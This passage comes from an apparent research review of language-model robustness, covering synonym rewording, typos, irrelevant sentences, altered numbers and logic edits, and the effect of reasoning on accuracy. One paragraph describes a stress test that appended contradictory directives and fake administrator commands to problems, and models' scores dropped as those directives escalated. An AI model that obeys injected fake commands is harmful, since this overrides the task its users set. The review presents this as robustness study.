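A high brittleness score can come from very few answers. A model that always gets 96% of the questions right, and gets the other 4% right half the time, is 98% accurate but has a brittleness score of 51%. The researchers also ran each version only once, so the score includes random variation in a model's answers.

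### Rewording

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that larger models can lose more accuracy than smaller ones. It tested 23 models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6. Larger models tended to lose more MMLU points to synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. They tended to lose less on SQuAD and on AMEGA, a test of medical advice, where the correlations were −0.47 and −0.67.

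The MMLU result is partly a floor effect. Guessing gives 25% on four-choice questions, and the smallest models started close to or below that, so their scores had almost no room to fall. The table compares models from three families and also gives the loss as a share of each model's score above guessing.

| Model | Original MMLU score | Points lost to synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
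|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2 | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen3 30B | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, larger models lose about the same share on MMLU as smaller ones, or somewhat less, so size seems to help only a little.

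The synonyms may also have damaged some questions. Kostić and colleagues told the rewriting model to keep technical terms, but in their example it changed "hierarchy of needs", the name of Abraham Maslow's theory, to "ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Without human scores on the reworded questions, we can't tell how much of the 7.7 points is due to fragile models and how much to worse questions.

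Other rewordings lowered scores less. In Brittlebench, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and all six open models by about a point or less. On Golsefid's reworded problems, o4-mini lost 1.5 points and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7.

Rephrasing or typing errors can still lower a model's success rate on individual difficult problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) describes an olympiad problem that GPT-5.2 solved on every attempt in its original form and on 60% of attempts after rephrasing. On another problem, typing errors cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 60% to 30%. The researchers picked these cases as examples, so these results don't show how common such failures are.

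Štefánik and colleagues tested whether a model's internal activity can predict when a model that answers correctly will still be correct after the input is edited. Their first two methods were right 58% and 69% of the time on a small sample, where guessing gives 50%.

### Distracting text

On GSM-Symbolic's 100 seed problems, adding irrelevant sentences lowered o4-mini's score by about a point and did not change Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Of the four models Golsefid tested, only GPT-4o mini had a large drop, of 21 points. Phi-4 mini, the weakest overall, was unaffected, so resistance to irrelevant sentences does not depend only on general ability. In Brittlebench, added phrases such as emotional appeals lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by nearly 15 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by less than two.

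Text that tells the model to do something else is more effective. Golsefid appended contradictory directives, ranging from mild suggestions to fake administrator commands. All four models fell below 80% of their ordinary accuracy as the directives escalated, though the two stronger models did so only at the highest level. These answers may not all be mistakes. The directives were in the same message as the problem, so a model that obeys them may be following instructions as its developers intended.

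### Changes that alter the answer

In mathematics, the nearest equivalent of a contrast set is an existing problem with new numbers. In one example from Barker and colleagues, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The altered version has 30 friends and "a fifth as many", for a total of 36. The researchers started from GSM8K problems that GPT-OSS 120B had answered correctly, and 732 altered versions passed their checks.

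GPT-OSS answered 87.8% of the new versions correctly, DeepSeek-R1 70B 80.6%, and Gemma 4 31B 74.2%. Barker and colleagues report these as drops of 12, 19 and 26 points from 100%, but only GPT-OSS is known to have solved all the originals. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 83.0% on the full set of original problems and Gemma 81.4%, so they lost 2.4 and 7.2 points relative to those scores. Their true losses probably lie between the two estimates, because the selected problems were ones GPT-OSS had solved and so were likely easier than the full set.

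Selection also affects the figure for GPT-OSS, but in the opposite direction from an adversarially collected test. Some of its correct answers were presumably lucky, so it would have scored below 100% on a second attempt at the same problems. The checks on the new versions were mostly automatic, and an unfinished answer could count as an error.

Other evidence suggests that strong models do well on school arithmetic when the numbers change. On two collections of shorter problems, the same three models scored between 96.6% and 100% after the change. This agrees with the results on GSM1k and on Cheng and colleagues' regenerated GSM8K problems.

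Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, made a subtler change to logic puzzles. They reversed a premise, for instance changing "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" to "to the left of", but only where a solver program confirmed that the final answer stayed the same. A model has to work through a different argument to reach the same conclusion. On one set of ordering puzzles, Gemma 3 27B scored 84.3% on the originals and 84.7% after up to four edits.

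The average was stable, but some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Thatikonda and colleagues conclude that models of every size they tested, up to 27 billion parameters, follow the logic inconsistently. Their averages understate the effect of the edits because puzzles that did not allow a given number of edits kept their original results. Some answers may also have changed through random variation, as they would if a model attempted the same puzzle again.

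Models do worst when an edit leaves a problem without an answer. Golsefid found that the models flagged missing information in 92% to 95% of cases, but the three commercial models flagged an impossible premise in only 7% or 8%. In the rest, they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number. This is close to what Jia and Liang called overstability, because the meaning has changed but the model proceeds as before. It affected o4-mini, the strongest of the four, as much as GPT-4o mini. However, the prompt asked for a final number, which discourages objections, and another language model judged the responses.

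### Reasoning before answering

Early attempts to close the gap by having a model write out its reasoning had little success. Gupta and colleagues found that adding worked explanations to the prompt did not raise Flan-T5's contrast consistency on any dataset they tested. Taking the most common answer from several lines of reasoning helped on only two datasets. Flan-T5 is an old model that was not trained to reason at length.

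Reasoning also did little to reduce the effect of typing errors on a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning raised the model's accuracy, but typing errors still lowered it by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without reasoning.

The size of the gap can be misleading, because it can grow even when scores on both tests rise. Without written reasoning, GPT-4o solved 42% of a sample of 100 GSM8K problems and 40% of the same problems with swapped letters. With written reasoning, it solved 90% of the originals and 70% of the altered versions. The gap grew from 2 points to 20, although the score on the altered problems rose by 30 points.

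That explanation does not apply to GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues ran the model with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high, on 100 items from each of four tests. The table shows average accuracy.

| Setting | Ordinary items | Neighbouring-key errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| Reasoning high | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning made no difference on ordinary items and was associated with lower scores on damaged ones. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. But for two independent samples of 400 items, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be five to six points, about as large as the observed differences. Results for single tests, such as a 23-point loss on GSM8K with swapped letters, rest on 100 items, including some with altered numbers that reasoning could not restore.

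The same model, with reasoning at its highest setting, lost only 3% on Golikov and colleagues' scrambled AIME problems, which look much worse to a human reader. One likely reason is that the scrambling destroys no information and the prompt usually explains how to undo it, so the model can reason its way back to the original text, whereas typing errors come with no such explanation.

A model's own long reasoning can also distract it. Golikov and colleagues gave models several unaltered, unrelated problems in a single prompt and scored only the last. All the open models, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when given it alone, while the closed models were more resilient. The researchers then measured attention, which sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the middle and late layers of the open models they examined, 10% to 16.5% of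 the attention went to the earlier problems and the models' work on them.
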